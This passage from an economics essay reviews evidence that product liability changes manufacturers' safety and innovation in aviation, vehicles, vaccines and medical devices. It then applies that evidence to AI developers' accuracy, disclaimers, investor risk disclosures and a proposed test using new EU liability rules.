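The 1994 law seems to have helped manufacturers. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, according to figures in Helland and Tabarrok's draft. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes because of liability, and both started again soon after the law passed.

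In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) argue that liability made flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and Nelson and Drews attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to the increase. Pilots kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some people instead built their own planes from kits or plans, and home-built planes crash more often.

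The size of this effect is debatable, because sales also depend on fuel prices, interest rates and the supply of used planes. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) examines whether lawsuits caused the industry's collapse.

Old AI models are less likely than old planes to stay in use for decades, since a developer can replace the model behind a service for everyone at once. Home-built planes are a closer comparison, because if liability made a careful developer's service much more expensive, some users might switch to a free model they run on their own computers. They would then have no company to sue, and the model might make more errors.

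### Three industries in which liability rose

If liability makes sellers more careful, products should become safer when lawsuits increase. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed the evidence from three industries and found little sign of this.

| Industry | Change in liability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Cost of claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate continued to fall, but more slowly than before |
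| Motor vehicles | Grew over the period studied, 1950–1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine | Lawsuits rose from two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987 | Vaccine did not become safer |

The review also includes five case studies of vehicle safety by John Graham. After the press reported that fuel tanks in the Ford Pinto had exploded, Ford changed the tanks. It also modified older cars that new federal standards didn't cover, although this could have looked like an admission of guilt. Graham concluded that concern about reputation and pressure from regulators were the main reasons for such changes. He did not find liability necessary for any of the improvements, but thought it might have been enough to cause or speed up some of them.

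These studies have weaknesses, some of which Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge. Most follow one industry over time without comparing it to a similar group whose liability stayed the same. Daniel Kessler and Daniel Rubinfeld, who reviewed some of this research, called it only suggestive because regulation and other influences on accidents may have changed at the same time. The vaccine result is especially hard to interpret because manufacturers may have had no incentive to make a safer vaccine, or may not have known how to make one.

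Buyers and regulators also watch planes, cars and vaccines closely. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may therefore do more to make the average widely sold product safer than it did for these three. It may also do more to prevent small AI errors, such as a wrong date in a sales report, because they attract little attention.

The three industries also show what happens when companies that already face liability face more of it, whereas AI disclaimers try to reduce liability to customers almost to zero. Facing some liability rather than none might make a manufacturer much more cautious, even if further liability adds little.

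### Lawsuits over medical devices

Studies of medical devices give stronger evidence that liability changes what sellers do, though it does not always make them improve their products faster. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They compared how often companies applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device when they were and were not facing a major lawsuit over that type of device.

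In a year without litigation, these companies had about a 37% chance of filing an application for the type of device concerned. During a lawsuit, the chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Other companies that made the same type of device also filed fewer applications, but the drop was half as large. Applications recovered starting around the second year after the litigation ended, and companies did not cut back on other types of device.

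The delay may be partly because a plaintiff's lawyers can use an improved design as evidence that the old one was defective. An AI developer might face the same problem. Suppose a user sues over a false answer about epilepsy medicine, and the developer then adds a check that would have caught the error. The user's lawyers could argue that the developer should have added the check earlier. Liability could therefore encourage a developer to prevent errors before anyone sues, but make it hesitate to fix them afterward.

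The devices that did reach the market seem to have been safer. Injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices that companies introduced during or after litigation. Companies were also more likely to file safety-related patents during a lawsuit. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient. Doctors may also have stopped using these devices on their sickest patients.

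Lawsuits over medical devices depended on whether people could find out about failures. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database. Only the public reports made a lawsuit more likely. AI has a similar problem, since each user sees only their own conversations and the developer may be the only one able to spot a pattern of errors. A developer could avoid lawsuits even without a disclaimer if no one else knew how often its model made a particular mistake.

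Galasso and Luo also describe their own 2017 study, which found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. Doctors do not make the devices, but doctors who can be sued have more reason to want ones that prevent injuries. This supports part of the case for making professional users responsible for AI errors. A law firm that fears malpractice suits may demand a more accurate model, and the developer may supply one even though its own contract disclaims liability. This works only if the firm can tell which model is more accurate.

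### When suppliers leave a market

Liability can also remove products from the market if it falls on a supplier that earns little from them. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with them. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay. Other suppliers feared similar lawsuits, and some stopped selling to implant makers.

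*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation in other medical implants fell sharply as a result. The 2019 draft estimated that implant patents fell 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. The comparison covers 1985 to 1995 and excludes jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy polymers from foreign suppliers. The suppliers' own research did not suffer noticeably. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that did not help to design or make implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

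The 2019 draft lists AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because harms are hard to predict and many companies that build products are small. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from general customers and $5 million from 50 start-ups that make medical apps. If patients could sue the developer whenever a start-up went bankrupt, and the developer expected to pay $8 million a year as a result, it might drop all 50. This would hardly affect its profits or its research, but patients would lose the good apps along with the bad ones.

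The new European rules make this a practical concern because they allow an injured person to sue the developer of a defective component. The implant study cannot show whether an AI developer would withdraw its model or improve it, because DuPont could not easily change how an implant maker used its polymer. An AI developer can test the apps built on its model, restrict some uses or charge more for risky ones.

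### What AI developers have done so far

AI developers have improved their models' factual accuracy while disclaiming liability for mistakes. For example, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell sharply with GPT-6 Astra. The threat of customers claiming damages cannot have been the main reason, because OpenAI's terms largely exclude such claims. Competition, reputation and researchers' own interest in the problem are more likely explanations.

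But this progress does not show that developers are doing enough. Suppose a developer spends $2 million on an improvement that brings in $3 million of extra sales. It turns down another that would cost $5 million, bring in $4 million and save customers $8 million. Outsiders would see the model become more accurate but would not know about the improvement the developer rejected.

DeepSeek's agreement with the Italian competition authority is the clearest example of legal pressure changing an AI product. The investigation probably led DeepSeek to agree to show permanent warnings, but it is harder to tell whether the company has spent more on reducing hallucinations than it would have anyway. In a copyright settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book files.

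OpenAI's October 2025 rule against seeking tailored legal or medical advice without a professional involved is a less clear example. OpenAI was already facing the Raine family's lawsuit, so the rule may have been a response to legal risk, but the timing does not prove it. The rule also restricted how people could use ChatGPT without changing how often it was wrong.

Timing is even weaker evidence of what caused changes in accuracy. Lawsuits over ChatGPT were pending both when the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell by nearly half and when it rose again in GPT-6.2 Astra, so crediting the lawsuits with the fall would require explaining why they did not prevent the rise.

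### What developers tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the main risks to their business. In its 2026 share-offering documents, Anthropic warned that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which cites Reuters. Agents can work for days with deep access to a customer's systems, and may delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. Anthropic also said it was unsettled whether the law would treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else.

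This suggests that a cap leaves a developer some incentive, because the cap might fail. In the earlier example, a customer pays $50,000 a year and suffers a direct loss of $1 million. Assuming the customer is sure to win its claim, the developer pays 5% of the loss if the cap is sure to hold. If there is a 20% chance that a court will reject the cap, the developer expects to pay $240,000, or 24%. But in the introduction's worked example, the developer had to bear more than 80% of the harm before liability alone would lead it to invest. To reach that level here, it would have to believe that the cap had more than about a 79% chance of failing.

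Regulators add to the uncertainty. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the filing disclosed an open inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the Free Press Journal, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that responsibility for an agent would fall on its developer or on the user who instructed it. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result nobody foresaw.

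Anthropic also warns that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If customers reward the developer that releases a model first, developers may test less. The company behind the chatbot Grok has warned that modes such as "Unhinged" carry a heightened risk of misinformation, but it still offers them, presumably because some users enjoy them.

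These warnings are weak evidence of how managers make decisions. Companies have a legal reason to mention every serious risk, since shareholders may sue over one they left out. Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Better evidence would be how much a developer had paid out under its copyright indemnities, how much it had set aside for claims over false output, and whether either figure had affected a decision about a model.

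### How to test the effect on AI

The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products first supplied after 8 December 2026, offer a chance to measure how AI developers respond to liability. Comparing a developer's models in Europe with its models elsewhere could miss the effect, because developers often sell the same model everywhere. If European liability led a developer to improve that model for everyone, the comparison would find no difference.

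It would be better to compare questions about drug doses with questions about tax, since the rules cover physical injuries but not purely financial losses. Suppose researchers ask the same developer's models both kinds of question before and after the rules take effect, with these invented results:

| Questions | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 5.0% | 3.5% | −1.5 points |
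| Tax | 6.0% | 5.0% | −1.0 point |

Both error rates might have fallen by one point without the new rules, because models generally improve. The extra half-point fall for drug doses would then be the estimated effect of liability. The comparison between older and younger planes uses the same logic.

The estimate would be wrong if models' answers to drug questions were improving faster for another reason, such as a popular new medical benchmark. Researchers could check this by measuring the trend in earlier models. They should also look for changes before 2024, when the European Union adopted the rules, because developers may have started preparing early.

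The test should count refusals as well as errors, since a model can avoid wrong answers by refusing more questions. Users who expect compensation may check answers less, so researchers could also record how often they check, as Helland and Tabarrok did with pilots' precautions.

Accuracy warranties could provide a narrower test. If a developer guaranteed the accuracy of its invoice reader to some customers before others, researchers could see whether it spent more on improving invoice reading than on improving similar tasks without a guarantee. They would need the developer's spending records, because a general improvement to the model could also make it read invoices more accurately.

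For the European test, researchers need to save answers from models on sale before the rules take effect, because developers often withdraw old models and nobody can collect answers from them afterwards.
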